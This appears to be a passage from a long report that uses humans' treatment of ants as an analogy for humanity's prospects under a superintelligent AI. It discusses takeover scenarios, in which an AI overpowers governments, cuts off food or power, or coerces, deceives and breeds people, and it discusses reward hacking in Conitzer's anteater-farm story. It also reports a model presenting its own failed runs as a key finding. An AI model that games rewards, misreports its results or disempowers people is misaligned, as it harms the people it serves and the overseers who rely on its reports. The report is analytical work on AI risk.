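The ants therefore delayed the builders by some months at most, and perhaps not at all. The government did not explain in its reply what the solution was or where the ants are now.

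### What the law demands

Berger (2024), in *Die fabelhafte Welt der Waldameisen*, explained the German rules to colleagues at Deutsche Bahn. Under a federal ordinance, all native wood ants that build mounds of needles and twigs are "specially protected". The federal conservation act forbids killing such animals or destroying their nests, so moving a colony generally requires an exemption from the local authority. A certified ant keeper must then carry out or supervise the move. Keepers usually qualify at weekend seminars run by the regional ant protection societies, and must take refresher courses for the authorities to keep accepting their expertise.

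The rule is weaker for some large projects. A railway scheme often has a landscape plan, which sets out the damage the project will do to nature and how the builder will make up for it. Berger told the planners that where such a plan exists, they need to consider wood ants only as part of it. The ants' safety then depends on whether the plan includes them.

A law can lead a builder who cares nothing about ants to protect them. Suppose the indifferent dam company faces a fine of 10 units for drowning a nest, and the chance that anyone notices is one in three. The expected fine is about 3.3 units, so the company pays 1 unit to move the nest. If nobody surveys the valley and the chance of discovery falls to one in twenty, the expected fine is only half a unit, which is less than the cost of moving the nest, so the company drowns it.

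### Moving a colony

English-language guidance calls the usual technique the German method because it comes from Germany's ant protection society. The Cairngorms National Park Authority's *Wood Ant Translocation* (2022) describes the steps. The team first scrapes out a hollow at a sunny new site. At least three people then start the move on a cool, dry morning in early spring, when the ants have come up into the mound to warm themselves and are still slow. They shovel the mound into sacks or barrels, filling each only halfway so the weight does not crush the ants at the bottom, and label the containers in order. One person watches for queens, since a colony without a queen dies out. At the new site, the team empties the deepest layer first and the thatch last, then puts out food. Somebody checks the old site for three days afterwards and collects any ants left behind.

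Kurier's *Der Ameisenflüsterer* (2026) follows Michael Unger, an ant keeper in the Austrian state of Burgenland, where the law also forbids destroying these nests. Unger moves nests that are in the way of forest roads, for example, lifting them out piece by piece with his bare hands. He smears the rims of his barrels with paraffin oil, which the ants will not cross, and says one has to accept the ants that crawl up his sleeves. A mound typically rises a metre above the ground, reaches about two metres below it, and can hold up to 5 million workers. Unger adds that forest owners benefit too, because the ants of one mound eat up to three kilograms of bark beetles a year. Wood ants may therefore be protected partly because they are useful.

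It is harder to establish how many colonies survive a move, because most researchers who followed transplanted nests wanted to control pests or test methods, not to clear building sites. Nielsen and colleagues (2018), in *Experiences in Transplanting Wood Ants into Plantations for Integrated Pest Management*, reviewed earlier attempts and made their own in Denmark. The table lists the attempts with clear counts and a British example from the Cairngorms guidance.

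| Ants and place | Moved | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| *Formica lugubris*, a German forest, 1965 | 25 nest fragments | 22 survived until 1973 |
| *Formica aquilonia*, Finnish forests | 26 nests | 20 survived |
| *Formica neoclara*, pear orchards in Washington state | 27 nests | 22 settled within 4 metres of where people put them |
| *Formica polyctena*, a Danish plot of conifer seedlings, 2014 | 30 nest fragments | The ants had entirely left 23 of the artificial nests after 28 days, and few remained in the other 7 |
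| Yellow meadow ants, moved with a tree spade | 5 nests | All 5 were active after 17 months |

The Danish result looks worse than it is, because many of the ants had built new nests nearby. When Nielsen's team changed the design and gave the ants wood they had already marked with their scent, colonies survived for at least a year in every type of plantation. *Nest Survival and Transplantation Success of Formica rufa*, a study from southern Turkey, accordingly counts a move as successful even if the ants abandon the transplanted nest, as long as they have started an active one from it.

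Survival also depends on the new surroundings. The Finnish figures come from *Survival of transplanted nests of the red wood ant Formica aquilonia* (Sorvari, Huhta and Hakkarainen, 2014), which examined how competition from other colonies and clear-cutting affected the transplants. Researchers can choose strong colonies and good sites, whereas a rescue team has to take whichever nest the construction threatens. Survival rates on building sites are therefore probably lower than the 77 per cent in Finland and 88 per cent in Germany, though those figures show that moving a nest can work.

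### The nests that nobody counts

The best record of rescues comes from Bavaria. Ameisenschutzwarte Landesverband Bayern's *Bericht über die im Jahr 2023 durchgeführten Maßnahmen* reports that 3,702 wood ant colonies were moved there between 1985 and 2023, or about 95 a year. Road building was the reason for 890 of the moves and reservoirs for 93, so people have repeatedly rescued ants from the kinds of projects that Musk and Hawking described. The most common reason, which applied to 1,058 colonies, was that the ants were bothering the neighbours. In July 2026, Südwest Presse's *A8-Ausbau bei Elchingen* reported that ten colonies near Ulm had to be moved before workers could start widening a motorway in the autumn.

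But the Bavarian society, which trains ant keepers and campaigns for ants, also complains that most building projects go ahead without anyone looking for ants. Planners have overlooked nests three metres across and a metre and a half high. When the society asks why, they usually answer that the client had not ordered a count and the conservation authority had not required one. Often an excavator driver is the one who notices a nest and reports it. The society says that builders destroy many colonies as a result, but it has no figure because those nests were never recorded.

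These species are better protected than most. According to Berger, Germany has 110 ant species, of which seven are wood ants in the narrow sense. People poison the smaller kinds in gardens, and the Bavarian society was dismayed to find councils using insecticide against them even in playgrounds. Britain does not protect wood ants by law, although its public bodies have a general duty to conserve wildlife. Most of the roughly 13,500 known ant species have no legal protection anywhere, and "too bad for the ants" accurately describes what happens on most of the world's building sites.

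Germany's treatment of ants supports the claim that care decides the outcome. Wood ants and garden ants are about equally helpless against an excavator, and neither can negotiate, but people go to some trouble for wood ants because enough people value them and their work in the forest. However, the care that mattered at Lichterfelde came from people other than the builder. Groth was annoyed by the nest there but still had to ask permission to move it, because they had made a law and could enforce it against him.

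This makes the German cases less reassuring for humans facing a superintelligence. A conservation officer can stop a developer because the state is stronger than the developer. If an AI were stronger than every government, nobody could force it to protect humans, except perhaps other AIs of similar strength. The AI would have to care about humans itself or have some other reason to keep them.

### The war on the fire ant

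In 1957 the US Congress funded a campaign to eradicate imported fire ants, and the Department of Agriculture planned to treat about 20 million acres in nine states. Red imported fire ants had reached Mobile, Alabama, from South America by the 1930s and spread across the South. They sting people and livestock, and their hard mounds get in the way of farm machinery.

Aircraft spread granules of heptachlor and dieldrin, two long-lasting insecticides, over farms, woods and towns. The poison killed fire ants, but also birds, fish and farm animals. Rachel Carson attacked the programme in *Silent Spring* (1962). She quoted an entomologist at Louisiana State University who called the programme a failure and said that more of his state was infested than when it began.

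In 1962 the department then switched to a bait of ground corncob soaked in soybean oil and a slow poison called mirex, which worker ants carried home and fed to their queens. A National Academy of Sciences panel concluded in 1967 that eradication was not feasible, but the spraying continued for another decade. It ended in 1978, after chemists had found mirex in human body fat and the Environmental Protection Agency had moved to ban it. Counting repeat treatments, officials had by then spread bait on well over 100 million acres, an area about the size of California. Estimates of the campaign's total cost range from about $150 million to $200 million. The biologist E. O. Wilson called it "the Vietnam of entomology". The ants kept spreading and now occupy more than 300 million acres.

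These people wanted the ants dead, so they weren't indifferent, and care is negative in the inequality. Their advantage in intelligence and machinery was enormous, and treating an acre cost less than two dollars, but the department could not kill the last fire ants across the South at any price it would accept. The bait killed most of the fire ants on treated land, but the survivors and newly mated queens flying in from elsewhere soon founded new colonies. The poison had also killed native ants that would have competed with them.

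Germany has a similar problem on a smaller scale. In September 2026 Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Ameiseninvasion in BW* reported that more and more towns in the south-west were fighting an introduced ant, *Tapinoma magnum*, with hot water and traps, at high cost. The newspaper's *Superkolonie* reported that one town had millions of ants under its streets and could no longer get rid of them permanently. Its *Invasive Insekten in Stuttgart* described progress at a car park in July, but it was still uncertain whether the treatment would remove all the ants even from that one site. That summer, other people in the region were carrying wood ants out of the path of a motorway.

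### Twenty quadrillion ants

Ants as a group are in no danger of disappearing, even after thousands of years of human building. Schultheiss and colleagues (2022), in *The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth*, combined counts from 489 studies and estimated that about 20 quadrillion ants are alive at any time, or some 2.5 million for every person. They contain more carbon than all wild birds and wild mammals together.

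Some species are doing worse, though biologists have few long-term counts. *Assessing Molecular Diversity in Native and Introduced Populations of Red Wood Ant* cites evidence that red wood ants have declined in some places and died out in others. *Consequences of Climate Change-Induced Habitat Conversions on Red Wood Ants* describes many nests vanishing from disturbed habitats in a Central European mountain range, and recommends moving nests before loggers clear a stand of trees. In the Bavarian district of Schwandorf, about 40 per cent of the 3,800 colonies that the ant protection society had mapped were dead by 2023. But in two managed forests in the wider region, nest counts rose by about 8 per cent over four to seven years.

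The society suspects that most of the ant deaths in Schwandorf came from a lack of food rather than from bulldozers. The ants may have found too few insects to eat in late autumn, and heat and drought may have weakened the trees and the aphids on them, whose sugary honeydew the ants need. These changes would have reached every nest in the district, including the ones that ant keepers had marked with stakes. An AI that altered the climate or the food supply could harm people in the same way.

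The survival of ants in general is weak evidence that humans would survive. Ants are safe largely because they are hard to remove. They are small and numerous, they live underground, and a fire ant queen can lay hundreds of eggs a day. Humans number only about 8 billion and take years to raise a child. Most of them live in places visible to satellites and depend on farms, power stations and water pipes that an enemy could cut off. The American campaign also stopped partly because the poison was reaching cattle, birds and the people who paid for it, and a machine that does not eat or breathe might have no such reason to stop.

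Unlike ants, humans can work out what is happening, hide on purpose, sabotage equipment and warn one another. These defences would make them harder to remove, but also more dangerous to leave alone.

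## Conitzer's ant-aligned humans and the size of the intelligence gap

Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and Oxford, wrote *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* as a chapter for a 2026 collection on the ethics of AI. It imagines humans who exist to serve ants and do what ants would want by the ants' own concepts. Looking after ants according to human ideas of ant welfare, as the keepers who move wood ants out of the way of motorways do, would not count as alignment.

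Conitzer worries that a superintelligence will have options no human could think of. No human author could describe such an option, so in his story humans stand in for the superintelligence and ants for humanity, as in Hawking's dam example. He can then describe an option that no ant could think of, such as an antifungal drug. Conitzer assumes that the humans obey the ants. He admits that ants could never have arranged this, and that people build AI whereas ants did not build people, but he only wants to know what success would look like.

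### Seven memoirs

The chapter tells its story through short memoirs by humans living under different kinds of alignment. The first narrator builds bridges for a colony and kills anteaters with a spear, and he cares more about the kill than about his own safety. He and his fellow humans do only jobs that ants can conceive of. When ants start dying in large numbers for no visible reason, the humans cannot tell whether this calls for a response, so they keep building bridges while colonies collapse. They could have discovered infectious disease, but serving ants never required them to study anything.

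In the next memoir, the humans have more freedom, and they feel deep satisfaction whenever they kill an anteater beside a colony. So they breed anteaters on farms that cover much of the land, drop each one next to an anthill, and then spear it. Sometimes the anteater eats a lot of ants first, which saddens them.

The sadness doesn't stop them because the satisfaction outweighs it, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a kill brings 1 unit of satisfaction, a failed release takes away 3, and 5 per cent of releases fail. Each release then brings 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.8 units on average. A thousand releases a year bring 800 units and leave 50 colonies ravaged. If wild anteaters used to ravage 10 colonies a year, the humans have increased that number fivefold.

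AI researchers call this reward hacking, and their usual example is the paper-clip machine. Conitzer points out that people can foresee that outcome, whereas the ants could not have foreseen anteater farms, and nobody could explain the farms to them afterwards. He thinks people may likewise never find out what a badly instructed superintelligence did to them.

The next three groups of humans are allowed to study the world, but under rules that would make anteater farming harder. The first identifies a fungus that is killing the colonies, but it still does only its old jobs for the ants, so the knowledge helps nobody. The second may only give the ants information. It tells them where food and predators are, although some ants cannot escape a predator even when they know about it. It cannot stop the fungus, because it has no way to explain infection to them. Conitzer compares this group to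 "Scientist AI", a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for an AI that answers questions and does not act. The third may act, but only in ways that ants would recognise. It slows the fungus for a while by steering infected ants away from the nest, but it is not allowed to develop a drug.

The sixth memoir comes from a human civilisation that holds the anthill sacred and may do anything except alter it or the rest of the ants' surroundings. These humans have filled Mars with laboratories and are spreading through the galaxy, all to keep the ants safe. They watch for new diseases, have begun to deal with meteorites and volcanoes, and plan to steer the Earth to safety as the Sun changes. The ants stay at home and do not know what a planet is. Conitzer thinks some readers would accept this outcome. He is uneasy about devoting a whole universe of minds to one species on one planet, and he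 suspects that the ants might have liked to live on other planets too, even in slightly different anthills, which the rule forbids.

In the last memoir, humans have set up a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences, which tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. The Council stopped asking the ants long ago and now interprets their behaviour. After some controversy, it decided that ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that time would pass more slowly for them and they could watch other colonies develop. The narrator, a lowly engineer who builds the spaceships, has no time to read the rival theories. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has an answer, because an ant that understood relativity would hardly be an ant any more. If the Council gave up and maximised the ants' pleasure minus their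 pain, it would be following its own opinion of what is good for ants.

### What goes wrong when the stronger party obeys

Conitzer finds none of these arrangements completely satisfactory. He concludes that if an AI were as far above people as people are above ants, people would struggle to give it sensible instructions, even if it followed them faithfully. Indifference is therefore not the only problem. In every memoir, the humans care a great deal about the ants, but the ants mostly die anyway. The inequality from the start of this report includes how much the stronger party cares, but not whether it knows what the weaker one would want.

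However, only the anteater farms leave the ants worse off than they would be without humans. In the four memoirs where disease destroys the colonies, it would have done so anyway, and the humans only fail to give help they could have given. The ants lose a lot without that help, but someone who mainly hopes that humanity survives superintelligence might gladly accept an assistant that builds bridges and never discovers medicine. Conitzer allows for this attitude and asks only that people who hold it admit what they are giving up.

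How much people would have to specify also depends on whether moral realism is true. This is the view that there are facts about right and wrong regardless of what anyone thinks. If there are, a superintelligence might discover them, and people could perhaps leave more decisions to it. But the right thing to do might be to let humanity die out gradually and fill the universe with lizards. If there are no such facts, the AI has no independent standard for correcting a bad instruction.

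Conitzer suggests that aligning a superintelligence may be "philosophy-complete", meaning that doing it really well would require solving every problem in philosophy. He adapts the term from "NP-complete" in computer science, which describes a problem where a fast method for solving it would also give fast methods for a huge class of other problems. Programmers facing an NP-complete problem usually settle for a method that works reasonably well instead of looking for a perfect fast one. He hopes alignment can be handled similarly, perhaps with help from less advanced AI or after a long period of reflection.

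### Why the gap may not be that wide

Talented researchers still work on the methods that fail in the memoirs. Conitzer thinks this is because many of them have a weaker AI in mind, sometimes without realising it, and he considers what that AI might be like.

There may not be much room above human intelligence. An AI might understand every subject about as well as a gifted person could understand one subject after a lifetime of study. People would be clearly inferior to it, but with effort they could still weigh in on its decisions. One reason to expect this is that human intelligence may be close to a local maximum, where any small change would reduce it. Conitzer finds this implausible because humans appeared so recently. He takes more seriously the idea that language, culture and help from AI let people keep extending their understanding. But this requires that nothing important lie permanently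 beyond human comprehension, and he does not see how anyone could be confident of that. As evidence against it, he says that a century after physicists developed quantum theory, people have made little progress towards a good intuitive grasp of it.

Conitzer considers it more realistic that an AI would far exceed people in only some abilities. It might be able to design and release an organism that kills everyone, yet be unable to develop a new scientific theory or keep itself running for more than a year. It could release the organism by accident, on someone's malicious orders or because of competition. He thinks it makes sense to study how to prevent such disasters whether or not superintelligence ever arrives.

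An AI might also imitate people extremely well while understanding very little, and occasionally make odd mistakes that reveal this. It could still outmanoeuvre people through speed and scale, or gradually erode something society depends on. Conitzer does not estimate how likely this is. He is not sure that such an AI differs much from one with a few outstanding abilities, and suggests that the two may lie on one spectrum.

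Conitzer also considers an AI that is not superintelligent but can build a superintelligence. If people only want to stop it from doing so, they mainly have to guard against accidents and against users who trick it. If they want its help in aligning the successor, Conitzer expects it to understand the problem about as poorly as they do, because it can't see the world as a superintelligence would either. Some help would be better than none, but perhaps an AI unable to build a successor could give the same help.

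Conitzer also considers an AI that is far more intelligent than humans but has no idea what being human feels like. He compares it to the scientist in a thought experiment who knows everything about colour vision but has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. The ant story is a poor guide to this case because the humans in it have experiences of their own.

### Can people understand anything?

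The strongest argument that people are not like ants comes from the Oxford physicist David Deutsch, who calls people universal explainers in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. According to Fourmilab's review, this means people can in principle explain everything, by persisting with conjecture and criticism or by building the tools they need. Eliason, in notes on the book, describes the view Deutsch opposes, that because our senses cannot detect neutrinos, we have no reason to expect our brains to understand them. In 1956 physicists detected neutrinos with instruments they had built, which supports Deutsch's view.

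Part of his case comes from the theory of computing. In 1936 Alan Turing described a simple machine that can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. A person with pencil, paper and a list of rules can do the same. So if a superintelligence is a computer whose only advantages are speed and memory, people can make up the difference with computers of their own.

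Turing universality cannot be the whole case, because a home computer from the 1980s has it and explains nothing. Deutsch thinks people can also create good explanations. *Book Review*, a summary of the book, defines a good explanation as one that "accounts for observations while being hard to vary". He thinks a mind either has this ability or lacks it, and that a mind with it faces no fixed limit. He regards the idea that other minds could grasp truths ours cannot as a kind of belief in the supernatural. According to *David Deutsch & Humanity's Infinite Reach*, a podcast interview, it follows that there is no categorical difference between people and a superintelligent AI.

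Ants lack this ability, and no amount of time or paper would help them understand the fungus. The memoirs depend on that limit. If Deutsch is right, humans don't share it, so a superintelligence could ask people what they want instead of appointing a Council to guess.

A difference in speed is still a serious practical obstacle. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year gets through 30 million words, so an explanation 3 billion words long would take a century. A hundred people could divide it and finish in a year, but each would have read only 1 per cent and nobody would have followed the whole argument. However, explanations are usually far shorter than the search that produced them. Students learn in a few months the calculus that took mathematicians generations to work out. A difference in speed therefore does not permanently prevent people from understanding an idea,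 but it matters a great deal when a decision cannot wait for them to catch up.

Memory is harder to assess. Paper can store any number of facts, but people can hold only a handful of things in mind at once, and understanding often means seeing how a large number of parts fit together. People cope by combining many ideas into one, as when an economist discusses the price of wheat without thinking about each farmer. Deutsch has to assume that every explanation can be condensed enough for a person to hold in mind, and Turing's result does not guarantee this. A computer can check each step of a very long proof, but people who rely on the check learn only that the theorem is true, and may have no idea why.

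Deutsch would probably not accept Conitzer's example of quantum physics. He believes quantum theory makes good sense once one accepts that it describes many parallel universes, and Barnum (2012), in a review of *The Beginning of Infinity*, counts his idea of a universal quantum computer among his major and lasting contributions to science. Many physicists do not accept the parallel universes, but they use the same equations as those who do, and engineers have used these equations to build lasers and transistors. Ants, by contrast, have no theory of fungi. The example shows that people can understand a subject partly, which puts them in a much better position than the ants.

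Partial understanding could still cause trouble. Suppose an AI offered people a plan whose value depended on whether the parallel universes exist. Physicists could calculate every measurable result and still disagree about what people were being asked to choose.

Examples can't settle whether some ideas are beyond human reach. Deutsch can list problems that once looked hopeless and that people have since solved, but the history of science contains only ideas that people managed to have. Conitzer can't name an idea that people are unable to have, so he argues by analogy with ants.

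People may not need full understanding to give good instructions. A patient can choose between two operations without knowing how the anaesthetic works, as long as the surgeon honestly describes the likely results. Nobody can have even that conversation with an ant, which is also one reason people do not trade with ants. If Deutsch is even partly right, Conitzer's problem becomes much easier, because the AI has to summarise its options rather than guess everything from people's behaviour. But the AI would decide what to leave out of the summary, and people may choose differently when the wording changes. It would have to work out which consequences people would want to hear about for options that no human has ever considered.

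### How AI compares with people in late 2026

Current AI is better than people at some kinds of reasoning and worse at others. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a mathematics test run by the research group Epoch AI. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since scored 97.6 per cent, as Latent Space reported, so the test can no longer measure progress. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* says that an unreleased model has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of seven problems with a million-dollar prize.

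The same company's models do worse at ordinary office work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models jobs that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and marked the results by the standards they apply to staff. The two best models, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it allowed them so little text that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer, and it presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even after seeing many examples of Epoch's clean ones.

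Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six newer models in November and reached the same verdict, as none met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt.

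METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a time horizon of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and finds that it doubles about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year.

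METR also set tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If Conitzer is right that alignment requires so much philosophy, this weakness is a problem, because people hope AI will help with alignment.

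The figures in hours are less reliable than the trend. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, notes that the human completion times for the new tasks are mostly estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent under every variation. The reanalysis also found that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

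Horizons in real use are also much shorter. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's figures with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal reports that the internal horizons are about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

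People, by contrast, exceed ants at every kind of general reasoning, although ants are better at following scent trails and can carry many times their own weight. The gap is also stable, since ants reason no better now than they did a century ago, whereas AI went from failing nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems to solving nearly all of them in little more than a year. At present, whether people or AI are ahead depends on the task and sometimes changes from month to month.

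Of the possibilities Conitzer describes, present AI is closest to a system that far exceeds people in only some abilities. Shallow imitation would explain the botched pilot experiment, but it hardly explains the Navier–Stokes result, because no human had produced a solution for the model to imitate.

AI has also begun to help build stronger AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's assessment of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. METR estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own research work probably accounts for most of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration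 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. At OpenAI, AI agents did 3.1 days of work for every human working day by mid-August, but people still set the research priorities and judged the results.

The models' weaknesses in late 2026 are poor evidence that the gap will stay small. A year ago METR rated every model "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations, but it now rates Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time, and Epoch's staff now leave part of that work to AI. When a model solves a problem that every mathematician who tried had failed to solve, it also becomes harder to believe that human ability is close to a natural ceiling, at least in mathematics.

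High scores do not show that an AI has ideas beyond human understanding, either. People wrote the questions in these tests and knew how to mark the answers, so a model with full marks might be slightly or vastly better than its examiners. To find out which, researchers would have to ask an AI to teach them something no person had discovered, and see whether anyone could learn it.

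## Grace's case for trading with ants, and the replies

Katja Grace (2023), who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, takes the title of her essay *We don't trade with ants* from a common reply to the suggestion that advanced AI might trade with humanity instead of killing it. She thinks people do not trade with ants mainly because they cannot ask an ant what it wants or offer it anything in return for its work, and that this reason does not apply to AI.

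As Grace understands it, the reply assumes that ants own nothing people want, and that if they did, people could just take it. She thinks this confuses trade with swapping objects of fixed value. Trade often creates something new, because one party can do what the other needs. Ants could mainly offer work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, carrying glue to a crack, looking for smoke inside a wall, or digging a tunnel for a water pipe so that nobody has to tear up the garden. They could also leave people's houses when asked, which would save the cost of killing them.

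People can get almost none of this by force. They can kill a colony and take its dirt and its tiny amounts of food, but they cannot make the ants clean a pipe.

### What a million ants would cost

An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a million ants eat about 2 kilograms. That much sugar costs around $3, and Grace raises the wage to $5 because the colony might want more than subsistence to give up foraging. To estimate how much work the ants could do, she considers a colony of meat ants, which takes weeks to strip a dead animal. If the colony strips a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot in three weeks, it carries off about 70 grams a day. She guesses that less than 50 grams of crumbs, the weight of a bread roll, fall on a small cafeteria's floor in a day, so the ants could clear it for $5. At the $35 an hour she found for light cleaning in the United States, $5 buys less than nine minutes of a human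 cleaner's time.

These figures are rough, but they probably underrate the ants. At 2 milligrams each, 70 grams a day would feed only 35,000 ants, so a million must be able to carry much more. They would need to, because their pay weighs 2 kilograms and the crumbs at most 50 grams. People are also fairly good at sweeping floors, and Grace expects ants to have a much bigger advantage inside pipes and on the walls of skyscrapers.

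Grace thinks people can't trade with ants because they can't tell the ants what they want done, or get them to see that they would receive something in return. She allows that language may not be the only obstacle. Ants may also lack the necessary concepts, and an ant may not have the memory or the stable identity to keep a promise it made five minutes ago. But even a very simple message would be useful. If a colony understood that it would get a plate of honey in the garden for leaving the house, both sides would gain.

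Humans and AI can already exchange messages like that. Conitzer's story about humans who serve ants suggests that a superintelligence might still be unable to explain most of its ideas to people. Grace thinks trade doesn't require most of those ideas. "Go over there and we won't kill you" uses no advanced concepts, and a plumber can mend a laboratory's pipes without understanding its research.

Grace herself points out the main weakness in her case. Ants can do many things that people can't, but AI will probably eventually be able to do everything that people can. Humans will then be less useful to AI than talking ants would be to humans. She wonders whether AI might want to trade with ants for longer than with people, since it could probably learn to talk to them. But AI could become very powerful well before it can do everything people can, and people might still be useful for some niche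 tasks until then.

A critic could say that a creature nobody can communicate with is useless, so the way people treat ants still shows how the powerful treat the useless. Grace partly accepts this, but answers that ants are unusually useless, because even a creature with no skills can usually get out of the way when asked. Ants that understood a warning could have walked out of Hawking's valley, and warning them would have cost the dam company almost nothing. People could save themselves this way only if they had somewhere to go, which is doubtful if the valley stands for the whole Earth.

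### Ants in the orange trees

Farmers have long used ants without talking to them. Grace's list of jobs includes pest control, which she dates to about AD 400. In the classic case, citrus growers in southern China bought nests of weaver ants, put them in their orange trees and laid bamboo poles between the trees so that the ants could patrol the whole orchard. The ants ate or drove off insects that would have spoiled the fruit. Mango and cashew growers have used weaver ants in the same way, and the Danish researchers who moved wood ants into plantations wanted similar pest control.

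The grower puts the nest where the ants' ordinary habits are useful to him, and the ants get a tree full of prey. This works only for jobs that ants already do, so most of Grace's list would still require communication. But the growers profit without the ants' agreement, and many of the replies to Grace are about people who profit from other animals in this way.

### Owning instead of paying

The essay drew more than a hundred comments on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with people who worry about AI risk. The essayist Gwern Branwen objected that people can communicate with plenty of animals, some of which even understand payment and exchange, and still don't trade with them. Lassie might earn millions for her trainer, but she gets only a biscuit and a scratch behind the ears. Branwen argued that people instead breed animals to behave, as they bred wolves into dogs, and find another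 animal if one resists breeding. Branwen gave the example of the Syrian wild ass, which never became a good mount and was driven to extinction after people had horses.

Some commenters defended Grace. One would gladly give a dog many treats if it would stop eating deer droppings, which can lead to high vet's bills, but had no way to explain the offer to the dog. Another pointed to how much people spend on their pets' welfare. Branwen left open how good the arrangement is for dogs and insisted only that it does not involve trade. In terms of the inequality, a dog that lives well because its owner loves it benefits from care, so it is poor evidence that creatures are rewarded for being useful.

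A commenter also raised slavery, which is a harder case for Grace. Slave owners could talk to the people they enslaved, who had skills the owners wanted and could remember a promise. None of the obstacles Grace finds to trade between humans and ants was present, but the owners still took the work by force.

Two steps of Grace's argument are in tension. One reason we can't force ants to work is that they don't understand orders. But a creature that can understand an offer can also understand a threat, so the ability to talk, which in her argument makes humans better trading partners than ants, also makes them easier to coerce.

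But coercion also has costs. Suppose a free worker produces 10 units a day for a wage of 5, which leaves the employer 5. Under guard, the same worker produces only 7, eats 2 and costs 1 to guard, which leaves 4. Even an employer who cares nothing for the worker would then pay the wage. But if tireless machines do the guarding for almost nothing and raise output to 8, coercion leaves about 6 and the employer stops paying. A superintelligence would probably be very good at supervision. Whether people could make coercion expensive again by resisting depends on their bargaining power.

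People treat today's AI systems much as Branwen says they treat dogs. In *Max H's Shortform*, Max H adapted Grace's title to "we don't trade with AI". A chatbot understands requests and does valuable work, but the company that runs it collects the money and retrains it if it does the work badly. This shows that being useful and fluent is not enough to earn a wage, though chatbots may not be a fair example of unpaid labour because nobody knows whether they have any wants that payment could satisfy.

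Some commenters noted that an AI might be able to alter people too, and faster than people turned wolves into dogs. Humans can hardly alter ants at present. If an AI bred or edited humans to be more obedient, some kind of human would survive because it was useful, much like the people Wells's artilleryman expects to be kept in cages.

### Do beekeepers trade with bees?

Commenters disagreed about whether beekeeping counts as trade. Some thought it did, though perhaps on exploitative terms, because beekeepers provide hives and syrup in return for honey and pollinated crops, and a colony can swarm and leave. Others replied that beekeepers breed the bees, sometimes by artificial insemination, move them around without their consent, replace their honey with cheaper corn syrup, and kill queens that won't cooperate.

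Beekeepers also deceive bees. When a keeper blows smoke into a hive, the bees react as if a forest fire were coming and fill themselves with honey for the journey, which makes them less likely to sting. Poison ant bait works by a similar trick, since ants take it for something good to eat. A stronger party that learns to communicate with a weaker one can therefore also lie to it, and may give up less by lying than by trading.

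Whether bees trade with people is largely a matter of definition, since both sides get something but the bees don't agree to the exchange. Either way, bees are a counterexample to the idea that a vast gap in intelligence makes the weaker party irrelevant. Almond growers in California plan their year around the arrival of hives. But bees have no say in how beekeepers run those hives, and a beekeeper who cares only about honey and pollination will make them comfortable only as far as that helps produce either one.

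### Four conditions for a deal

One commenter listed what trade with ant colonies would require:

1. People could communicate cheaply with the colonies.
2. The colonies kept their bargains.
3. People could find some useful class of tasks that the colonies would do reliably.
4. People could not make a technology that did the same work with fewer resources. Such a technology might be a breed of ant that eats less and accepts a smaller share of the gains.

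Grace puts most weight on the first condition, but several readers thought she underrated the third. A colony that agreed to clean the cafeteria would still have to plan the job, judge when the floor was clean enough and find the bin after a janitor had moved it. Ants have suitable bodies for many of the jobs Grace suggests but lack the flexible thinking, so they are useful mainly when people want what ants evolved to do. On this view, ants are limited by their thinking as well as their signalling, and humans could be limited in the same way when dealing with a far more intelligent AI.

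Another commenter suggested that many of the jobs need no more understanding than a dog has. People could probably train an ant colony to do them if it had a dog's mind. Humans understand much more than dogs do. They can follow long instructions, notice when something has gone wrong and promise to return at an agreed time, so an AI could get a trench dug by describing it to them.

The description might still take more time than it saves. A machine as fast as the one Harris imagines might design a digger rather than wait for a person to answer. Similarly, a busy manager sometimes does a small job herself because explaining it to someone else would take longer.

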